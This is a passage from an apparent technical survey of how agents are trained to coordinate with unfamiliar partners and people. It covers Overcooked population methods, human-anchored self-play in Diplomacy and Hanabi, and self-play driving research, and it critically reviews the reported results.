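An agent also needs time to learn about its partners during play. The football agent had several attacks to identify its team, but a car merging into traffic may meet each driver once, for a few seconds. The car needs to know most of what it will use about drivers beforehand. In tasks like this, an average score can hide rare disasters, and Barrett and colleagues note that testers can use the worst result instead.

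### Dividing the task as people do

An agent can also be easier to work with if it divides the task into the same steps as its partner. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, HA², built for Overcooked. One part of HA², the manager, chooses a subtask that a person would recognise, such as "put an onion in the pot", and the other part, the worker, makes the individual moves.

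Training the worker and the manager separately should prevent some strange habits. An ordinary agent might learn to hold an onion until its training partner stands in a particular spot, because that happened to precede high scores. The worker earns reward for completing its own subtask, whatever the partner does, and the manager doesn't control movement.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained one version with a model of human play and another with a varied pool of artificial partners. They compared each with an ordinary agent that was also trained for 48 hours with the same kind of partners. In the human study, 47 people took part in the first comparison and 24 in the second, playing 80-second rounds with each of the two agents being compared.

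| | Trained with a human model | Trained with a varied pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Score with artificial partners, ordinary agent** | 102.5 | 133.0 |
| **Score with artificial partners, HA²** | 151.6 | 157.0 |
| **Share of comparisons in which people preferred HA²** | 58% | 65% |

When paired with people, both versions of HA² scored significantly higher overall than the ordinary agents, by at least 18%. People also rated the HA² agents as easier to understand and more cooperative.

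HA² doesn't adapt in the way PLASTIC does. Its network takes only the current situation as input, so it can't use earlier moves to infer how its partner plays. Part of the gain may come from people adapting to an agent whose actions make sense to them. The method also requires someone to list the subtasks, which is easy in Overcooked but harder in tasks with less obvious steps.

Another hierarchical agent does try to adjust to its partner's skill. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that the agent scored 22% to 47% higher with people than HiPT did, an earlier agent with a similar two-level design.

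### Teams of changing size

Real teams also gain and lose members. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends ad hoc teamwork to settings where several agents from one designer work with a varying number of unfamiliar agents, as when one company's warehouse robots have to work with another's.

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a pursuit task in which teammates can join or leave during play. Its training method gradually widens the range of partners and surroundings, and it outperformed self-play and two population-based methods. The policies also worked on real drones and four-legged robots without further training.

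A change in team size is easier to handle when the same policy controls every agent, because the agents have no conflicting habits to reconcile. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), five carriers that share a policy are holding a round table when one lets go and walks away. The other four spread out around the rim and carry the table to its destination.

Tests that team a machine with several people are still small. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a study in which ten people each played with one machine partner and ten pairs of people played with a machine as the third member. In a team of three, the machine has to adapt to two people who are also adapting to each other.

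## Training with a varied population of artificial partners

An agent learns to adjust to its partners only if it practises with a variety of them. Recordings of people are scarce and expensive, so many researchers simulate varied partners instead. One such method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, produced the most successful agent in Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked trial.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The method has two stages, one to build the pool and one to train the agent:

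1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each starting from a different random network.
2. Keep three copies of each: the untrained agent, a half-trained one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one.
3. Freeze all 96 copies, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent that plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool.

The new agent learns an approximate best response to the whole pool by maximising its average score J(π, ρ) over the 96 partners ρ. It has a memory of the game so far, so it can treat different partners differently. Finished agents from separate runs may have settled on different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled players. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

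Strouse and colleagues also trained a version with only the finished partners. The table gives average deliveries per game.

| Test partner | Full pool | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| **Human proxy** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Including the early copies helped more than making the pool very large. With the human proxy, the average rose from 8.4 deliveries with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

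In the human trial, each person played four games in each of five kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). People also clearly preferred it to the self-play agent, but their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

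The comparison with human data was not very demanding, because the human model had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen.

### Partners that differ in strategy

Self-play runs that start from different random networks can still produce the same strategy. If self-play nearly always finds the same routine, as it does with plant-collecting in the Stag Hunt, more runs only add copies of it. Li and colleagues describe a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learned to make only onion soup, so it worked well with people who also made only onion soup but spoiled the soup of anyone who wanted to use tomatoes.

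Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward the population for variety. Their method, MEP, averages the policies of all n agents,

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s),

and adds a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) to the reward whenever an agent takes action a in situation s. The bonus is large for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. Suppose two agents learn the passing game, each practising with a copy of itself. If both keep left, the average policy has an entropy of 0. If one keeps left and the other right, its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. Both agents score a perfect 1 with their own copies either way, so the bonus favours the population with two conventions. Two coin-tossers would have the same entropy but score only ½.

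A varied pool of partners doesn't help if the new agent neglects the difficult ones. An agent that scores 200 with nine partners and 0 with a tenth averages 180, which is higher than the average of an agent that scores 170 with all ten. MEP therefore ranks the partners by how badly the new agent scores with them and draws the worst ones more often. With Zhao and colleagues' settings and 15 partners, the hardest partner would appear in about 23% of games and the easiest in fewer than one in 10,000.

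They tested the agents with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, MEP scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and about as well as pairs of people. But their version of Fictitious Co-Play started from 10 self-play agents instead of 32, and they took the self-play scores from Carroll and colleagues' earlier trial.

Agents can also act differently without having different strategies. For example, two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may still work well together. A method called CoMeDi therefore looks for agents that score well with their own partners and badly with each other. Agents trained this way may learn to recognise unfamiliar partners and deliberately ruin the game. CoMeDi discourages this by also training agents starting from situations that mixed pairs have reached.

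Li and colleagues' method, COLE, concentrates on partners that cooperate poorly. It grows a population one agent at a time:

1. Pair every agent with every other and record the joint scores.
2. Estimate how well each agent works with the rest, and give the worst cooperators the highest probabilities φ.
3. Train a new agent π to maximise Σ φ(ρ) J(π, ρ) + α J(π, π), where the last term keeps it good at playing with a copy of itself.
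4. Add it to the population and repeat.

COLE checks for progress by finding the partner with which each existing agent scores highest. Ideally, that partner is always the newest agent. Li and colleagues found that MEP often failed this check. Its average score kept rising, but many agents in the population still did better with older partners than with newer ones.

In a human trial of COLE, 130 people played with two agents in five kitchens and then compared them. They tended to prefer the COLE agent to the alternatives. COLE also outscored earlier methods when paired with a human proxy and with unfamiliar agents. However, it finds its difficult partners among agents it has trained itself, so it can only prepare for human habits that resemble those agents' habits.

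### Generating new partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pool with a model that can produce any number of partners. The method, GAMMA, uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network compresses the record of a game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. The other uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Drawing new numbers produces a new partner, which may blend styles from the recorded games. The learning agent plays with a new partner in every game.

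The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. When both are used, the model first learns from 100,000 games between artificial agents and then adjusts to a small number of human games. It also generates new partners whose styles are close to the human players' average.

Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second kitchen adds tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

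| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious Co-Play pool** | 26 | 34 |
| **Generated from that pool** | 58 | 65 |
| **CoMeDi pool** | 57 | 27 |
| **Generated from that pool** | 72 | 35 |
| **MEP pool** | 76 | 64 |
| **Generated from that pool** | 81 | 88 |
| **Model that imitates people** | 54 | 85 |
| **Generated from human games** | 60 | 78 |
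| **Generated from MEP and human games** | 91 | 93 |

Generated partners did better than the pool or model they replaced in seven of eight comparisons, although the difference for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. Some reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which is plausible with 80 participants only if the analysis treated many observations from the same person as independent. The tests therefore probably overstate the significance of the differences.

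CoMeDi scored low in Multi-strategy Counter because none of the agents in its population used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin a pot together beyond repair, and CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage kept that combination out of the population. As a result, the model trained on those agents' games never generated a partner that used tomatoes.

The simple human model scored 85 in that kitchen, well above all three artificial pools and not significantly below the best agent's 93. In Strouse and colleagues' trial, by contrast, an artificial pool beat a human model. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues built their Fictitious Co-Play pool from eight self-play agents instead of 32 and had more recorded human games. Human data may also be more useful when a kitchen allows several recipes, because self-play can easily miss one that people like.

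### Varying the task instead of the partner

Population methods usually train an agent with many partners in one kitchen, maximising the average of J(π, ρ) over partners ρ. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time, maximising the average of J(π, π) over kitchens.

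Changing the layout of a game each time might also prepare an agent for new partners. In one small game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. If the grid is fixed, self-play agents can agree that red always goes up and blue always goes down, which fails with a partner that has learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, this rule stops working, and the agents have to pay attention to where everyone is. Agents trained this way earned 0.93 of the maximum reward with partners from other training runs, in a grid they had never seen. A perfect partner would earn about 0.96.

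For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained "cross-environment" agents on these kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, scored nothing with unfamiliar partners, which is not surprising because they had never seen another kitchen. More tellingly, the cross-environment agents also had higher cross-play scores in the standard kitchens than the single-kitchen agents, even though only the latter had trained there.

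Eighty people then played with the agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agents scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves. But people rated the cross-environment agents as better partners than E3T, and bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents give way to people more readily, which lowers the score when the person is following a poor plan.

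Tasks and partners can also vary together. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses 6,000 generated kitchens and frozen earlier versions of the agent as partners. The program looks for the combination of partner and kitchen with the lowest joint score and gives the agent more practice with it. Similar methods for competitive games choose tasks by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the actual one. In tests with a human proxy in five new kitchens, choosing by joint score worked better than choosing by regret, and the method beat three alternatives. The paper also reports better results than the alternatives with real people.

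A low joint score may mean either that the partners are coordinating badly or that the kitchen is so awkward that nobody could score well in it. The program checks that every kitchen is solvable, but it doesn't check how high a good team could score.

### Unfamiliar situations and the new kitchens

The success of varied kitchens fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that agents in Overcooked mostly need practice in a wider range of situations. In Counter Circuit, such practice raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140, and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues also tested Carroll and colleagues' agents in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

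Players of the original game have little need for shared conventions because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current state of the game, and they fail only if their plans clash immediately.

Fictitious Co-Play's score with the human proxy fell by more than half when Strouse and colleagues removed the early, less skilled copies from the training pool, even though the pool still contained 32 separately trained experts. Clumsy partners create odd situations, so much of the method's benefit may come from wider practice rather than exposure to other conventions. That practice is still useful with people, who also create odd situations, but the results give little evidence about whether the method helps in tasks where partners must agree on a code.

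Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to test such tasks. Cooks see only their surroundings, recipes vary, and often only one cook can see which recipe to make. There are three kinds of kitchen, each with two layouts:

- **Grounded Coordination:** the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, at a cost in points. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on a counter.
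- **Test-Time Protocol Formation:** there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to build a code as they play.
- **Demo Cook:** there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can start making the dish, and the other has to infer the recipe from the ingredients.

The table shows average cross-play scores. Wrong deliveries cost points, so scores can be negative.

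| Kitchen | Self-play | Wider range of situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded, simple** | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| **Grounded, ring** | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| **Test-time, simple** | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| **Test-time, wide** | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| **Demo, simple** | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| **Demo, wide** | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own training partners, so agents trained by all four methods lose most of their score with unfamiliar partners in most of these kitchens. Training with more varied partners helps substantially in the simple Demo kitchen, where a cook can infer the recipe from the partner's actions, but it helps much less where the partners need a shared code.

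Fictitious Co-Play scores best in four of the six kitchens but never above 46. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of training partners. Cross-play may also understate how well this method would work with people, because it pairs two agents that have learned to adapt to frozen partners and have never met a partner that adapts to them. Chirra and colleagues report that policies written as computer code by language models have since scored far higher in all six kitchens.

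### Does the population contain anyone like a person?

Chirra and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it remains unclear how to construct a population that covers the partners an agent is likely to meet. This is the main objection to the approach. A population can be very diverse by any measure its designers choose and still contain no partner that behaves like the human the agent has to work with.

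Suppose an agent scores at least C with every member of its population, and a person's probability of taking each action is always within a fraction ε of some member's. Zhao and colleagues proved that the agent then scores more than C(1 − ε)ᵀ with that person in a game of T steps. In a 400-step game with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed score is less than 2% of C. Real scores will usually be much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is weak unless the population contains a near-perfect copy of the person.

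Training with a separate partner for every kind of person quickly becomes impossible as the number of habits grows. Ten independent habits with two options each, such as which pot to use first or which way to walk around a counter, can combine in 1,024 ways. A pool of 32 fully trained agents would include at most about 3% of these combinations.

However, an agent may not need to have met a partner's exact combination of habits. If it has learned to respond separately to a partner's direction of travel and choice of pot, it can handle new combinations of the two. If self-play runs in Coordination Ring were equally likely to go either way round, 32 of them would almost certainly include both directions. The human trials support this view, since the agents worked well with people they had not trained with. But these trials used short games in a few small kitchens, and the people did some of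 the adapting. In Liang and colleagues' trial, about half the participants were new to Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games.

The reply also assumes that each relevant habit appears somewhere in the pool, and the tomato cooks show that it may not. Liang and colleagues used their model to map styles of play and found that the artificial agents occupied only part of the area covered by human games. Generated partners filled in more of it, and a small set of human games helped direct the generator to the right region. This approach answers the objection best, but it still requires human data.

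Training on varied tasks avoids the need for a population of partners, but it only removes habits that stop working when the task changes. An agent that practises with copies of itself in thousands of corridors can still learn to keep left, because keeping left works in every corridor.

Even a population that contains every human habit doesn't show how common each one is among people. Suppose half the partners in a pool keep left and half keep right, and the agent has to choose a side before it can see what its partner does. Either choice matches half the partners in training, so chance decides which side the agent learns, even if most people keep right. Methods that give extra practice with difficult partners don't help, because they weight partners by difficulty and not by how often the agent will meet them.

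## Anchoring self-play to human behaviour

Recordings of people show how common each habit is, which a pool of artificial partners cannot. An agent that only imitated the recordings would copy people's mistakes, so researchers combine imitation with self-play. They first fit a model, called the *anchor policy*, to the recorded behaviour, usually by behaviour cloning, and freeze it. The agent then practises with copies of itself, but training penalises it for acting differently from the anchor. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents already learned in a similar way, by self-play plus practice at predicting a small sample of behaviour from the group they would join.

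### How the penalty works

The penalty usually depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and τ(a) is the anchor's probability for the same action, the divergence is

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

It is zero when the agent behaves exactly as the anchor does, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. With Q(a) for the value of an action, meaning the return the agent can expect after taking it, the agent maximises

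Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

The number λ sets the price of departing from human behaviour. Researchers call such a penalty *regularisation*. The policy that maximises this sum has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent starts from the probability that a human would take each action and scales it up according to the action's value. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this rule, in a method called piKL, to choose moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

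Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, but people choose it only 10% of the time. The odds that the agent chooses it are (0.1/0.9) × exp(1/λ).

| λ | How often the agent chooses the better action |
|---|---|
| **Extremely large** | 10% |
| **2** | 15% |
| **1** | 23% |
| **0.5** | 45% |
| **0.1** | 99.96% |

At λ = 0.5, always choosing the better action earns 1 point but incurs a penalty of 0.5 × log(1/0.1), or about 1.15 points, for a net score of about −0.15. Copying people incurs no penalty and earns 0.10. Choosing the better action 45% of the time gives the highest possible net score, about 0.25.

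When two actions are equally valuable, the exponential factors cancel and the agent chooses between them as people do. An anchor can therefore select the human convention from several that work equally well.

In self-play, however, an action's value depends on what the agent's copies do, and a weak anchor can leave them stuck on the wrong convention. In the passing game, if people keep right 81% of the time but all the copies currently keep left, keeping left earns 1 point and keeping right earns 0. At λ = 0.1, the odds of staying on the left are (0.19/0.81) × exp(10), more than 5,000 to 1, so the agents stay there. At λ = 0.5, the odds are only 1.7 to 1, so some copies switch to the right. This makes keeping right more valuable to the others, and the group shifts until it keeps right about 96% of the time. With these numbers, keeping left stops being stable once λ exceeds roughly 0.22.

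### Diplomacy with six people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes Diplodocus, an anchored agent from the team that built DORA, the Diplomacy agent that learned without human games. Diplodocus avoids having to choose between a strong anchor and strong play by using different values of λ for different purposes. When it predicts what everyone might do, it treats the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, and the types with a high λ stick closely to human habits. For its own move it uses a very low λ, usually 0.0001, so it will give up a human habit for a tiny gain. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, and at that setting a gain of a tenth of a percentage point multiplies an action's odds by exp(10), about 22,000.

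The team tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each with six people who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
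|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | Self-play, stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | Self-play, weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | Approximate best response to a model of people | 23% | 6 |
| **DORA** | Self-play, no human data | 13% | 32 |

An equal share is 14.3%, so DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player version, was about average among people in the full game. This is direct evidence for what the earlier tests with human-like programs had suggested, though the failure is milder than those tests might have implied.

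The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament results don't distinguish Diplodocus from the best human players, or clearly from BRBot, as the team acknowledges. In a larger set of games against a mixture of other agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

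Starting from human play alone doesn't give an agent the same benefit. An agent that started this way but had no penalty afterwards became worse at predicting human moves as self-play went on, and it scored only 15% against the mixture of agents. Diplodocus-High continued to predict human moves accurately while its score rose.

### Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the same idea to two-player Hanabi. They began with about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena and used the anchor in three places:

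1. They cloned the human players, then let the cloned model look ahead with piKL at several values of λ. This produced imitations of players at different skill levels.
2. They trained an agent as a best response to those imitations, with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for straying from the original human model.
3. During play, the agent looked ahead again to catch serious mistakes in positions it had not seen in training.

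In the second step, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a). With λ = 0.1, a move that people make 1% of the time has to be worth about 0.39 points more than one they make half the time. When moves have similar values, the agent therefore favours the one people make more often. The λ log τ(a) term is meant to stop the agent from exploiting quirks of the human model that no real person shares. An ordinary best response scored 23.19 with the cloned model, while two copies of the model scored 19.72 together. Hu and colleagues suspected that some of this gain came from such exploitation.

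In the first trial, 56 people each played one game with the anchored agent, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. A team that lost all three lives scored 0.

| People tested | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the anchored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 56** | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| **17 beginners** | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
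| **23 intermediate players** | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| **14 experts** | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts were. The evidence is fairly weak, because the anchored agent led the experts by 2.6 points and the two averages have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.5. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

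In the last row of the table, experts did far better with each other than with either agent, probably because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Those experts mostly play on other websites, so the training data included few of them. An anchored agent learns the habits of the people in the recordings, and here that helped less with players who had learned a different system.

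A second trial paired experts with the two agents in 224 alternating games. The experts averaged 22.2 points with the anchored agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect 25 in 32% of games with the anchored agent and 23% with the other (p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three uses of the anchor separately, and neither trial included a plain self-play agent. Dizdarević and colleagues later built their human proxies because such trials are expensive.

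### A driver that learned without people

Hundreds of thousands of recorded games are hard to find outside popular websites. Driving researchers disagree about whether they need human recordings at all. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driver on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human recordings. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They report the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including scenes recorded in real traffic, and an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

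Gigaflow looks like a counterexample to the claim that self-play produces habits unsuited to people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, respond that human knowledge entered through the design of its training. Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, and its designers varied the simulated drivers and their vehicles. Rewarding a car for keeping to its lane, for example, teaches it part of the human convention. On this view, recordings supply the same knowledge with less work.

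An attempt to build a similar driver shows what can happen when the rewards omit a convention. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They followed Gigaflow's general recipe, with rewards for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. Each simulated driver had its own mix of rewards, so some put avoiding collisions above all else and others gave it little weight.

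Sisask and colleagues did not reward the policy for yielding at stop lines, partly because they had not found a general way to determine whether a car had yielded. To test what the policy had learned, they set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the line was meant to make the other car wait. When they hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

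This is a clear case of copies coordinating well with each other in a way that would mislead people. Two copies can work out who goes first from their positions and speeds, but a person on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not be watching for anything else.

The policies also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. On test routes in the CARLA simulator, a policy would sometimes pull out to pass a slower car while another vehicle approached. Both would brake, and then neither would make room. In training, another copy of the policy would have controlled the other vehicle and could have learned to resolve the standoff.

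Other failures came from loopholes in the rewards. The penalty for running a red light applied only when a car touched the stop line in its own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. It gave way to 85% of pedestrians already on a crosswalk, mostly by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb.

Gigaflow's driver scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes and had almost no violations at stop signs or red lights. The Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30, but they have about a tenth as many parameters and had never seen CARLA's maps before the test, so their results don't refute Gigaflow's. The results do show that self-play can't be relied on to produce a traffic convention by itself. Sisask and colleagues propose larger models and more explicit rewards, and suggest using human data for behaviour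 that is hard to put into a reward.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues studied how much human data an anchor needs, using a method they call *spiced self-play*. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The deliberately crude reward is +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

The anchor learned from 200 scenes, or 30 minutes, of driving by people at the wheel of Waymo's cars. A new policy π then learned from 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Training minimised

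L(π) = L_PPO(π) + λ × E[D(τ ‖ π)],

with λ = 0.075. The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and falls as the policy earns more reward. E stands for the average over situations that the policy itself encounters. The anchor can therefore correct the car in places where no recorded driver went.

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's, so the exponential rule doesn't apply. D(τ ‖ π) is large when the agent almost never does something that people often do. In the two-action example, this penalty would lead the agent to choose the better action 59% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 91% at λ = 0.1. Even with a weak penalty, the agent still sometimes takes a common human action that piKL would almost never take.

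In the main test, Cornelisse and colleagues placed the agent in 10,000 new scenes where all other road users replayed their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The imitation model learned from the full dataset, 52 days of driving.

| Training | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
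| **Self-play, no anchor** | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **Self-play, 10-minute anchor** | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play, 30-minute anchor** | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play, 3-hour anchor** | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **Self-play, 30-hour anchor** | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| **Imitation only, 52 days** | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly reduced them further. But the anchored car also left the road more than twice as often, so the combined failure rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The anchor itself may cause some of the road departures. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements through the simulator's limited set of actions, the cars crossed a road edge in 1.2% of cases, so an agent that imitates people in that simulator will do the same.

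The 30-minute figure also covers only the anchor's training data. The starting positions and destinations for self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours of traffic).

Crashes were milder as well as rarer with an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each at-fault collision changed the car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of collisions without an anchor and 2.0% with one, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The reported average fell less, from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second. However, the 2.10 figure can't be right if the reported shares are, since they imply an average of at least 2.5, so the exact severity figures need some caution.

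It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from human conventions and how much from driving more slowly. The unanchored agent finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored agent, because rewards that arrive sooner count for more in training. A slower car has more time to react and hits things less hard, even if the agent driving it has learned no human conventions. The anchored car also followed the recorded drivers' paths more closely, with an average sideways error of 1.3 metres instead of 2.4. Comparing the anchored agent with an unanchored one limited to human speeds would help separate the two effects.

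### The hardest scenes

Many of the recorded scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 in which the car's path crossed those of other road users most often, and ran each agent ten times in every scene. They also replaced the recordings with simple programmed drivers that follow a lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

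| Training | Recorded traffic | Programmed drivers that react |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, no anchor** | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| **Self-play, 30-minute anchor** | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| **Self-play, 3-hour anchor** | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| **Self-play, 30-hour anchor** | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| **Imitation only, 52 days** | 2.7% | – |

The anchor still helps in recorded traffic, but the anchored agents' lead over imitation in at-fault collisions has almost vanished, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that the margin is the same as before. The agent with the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without an incident in 93% of runs, compared with only 43% for the imitation model. When the other drivers react, the anchor helps less, and with three hours of data its benefit is too small to distinguish from chance.

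Training in more scenes reduced collisions much more than the anchor did. Agents trained in only ten scenes caused collisions in 46% of these runs without an anchor and 35% with the 30-minute one. With 50,000 training scenes, the rates were 4.9% and 2.6%. As in Overcooked, much of the apparent difficulty in coordinating with people is a lack of experience, which an anchor can't supply.

### Larger anchors and none

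Two projects from the company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, take opposite approaches. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor, trained on many recorded scenes, that receives the positions of all road users. The agent being trained observes only its surroundings. Its training adds a KL penalty and an extra reward for each action that is likely under the anchor.

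Waymo's realism score compares the speeds, distances and road positions of simulated traffic with those of recorded traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anchored agents scored 0.741, unanchored ones 0.710 and the best imitation model 0.766. The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. Agents trained with a small anchor that itself scored only 0.64 still reached 0.73, which suggests that a rough model of human behaviour is enough to guide self-play.

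*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no demonstrations. It trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, giving each type its own physics and rewards. For example, pedestrians lose points for walking in the road, and cyclists gain points for staying near the edge of the lane. On a later edition of the same test, SHRED scored 0.721, compared with 0.717 for SPACeR and 0.752 for an imitation model. SHRED's score fell to 0.686 when all road users had the same physics and rewards.

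The difference between SHRED and SPACeR is tiny, and SHRED's specialised rewards again rely on people's knowledge of how traffic should look. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that conventions missing from the rewards, such as finer right-of-way rules, may not emerge. Still, the result weakens the case that only recordings can make self-play look human. SHRED also benefited from training with a mixture of road users. It scored 67.5 on 80 difficult planning scenes, while a version trained with other cars and scripted pedestrians scored 54.2.

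Training a policy with copies of itself doesn't always help. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in having the learning policy control up to ten other vehicles as well as its own, in a simulator where some of the other cars follow fixed rules.

The realism score is a doubtful guide to cooperation, because an agent can score well by resembling past traffic without being good at dealing with the driver next to it. In an example from Chang and colleagues' SPACeR paper, a recorded car turns into a car park, and a simulated car that safely drives straight on loses points. If faulty sensor data makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a simulated car gains points by hitting it too.

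### From the simulator to the street

Drivers in recorded traffic can't react to the agent by braking, waving it through or getting annoyed. Testing against recordings exposes a car that counts on others to give way, which was the problem in Tartu, but it reveals little about how people would respond to a car that drives cautiously.

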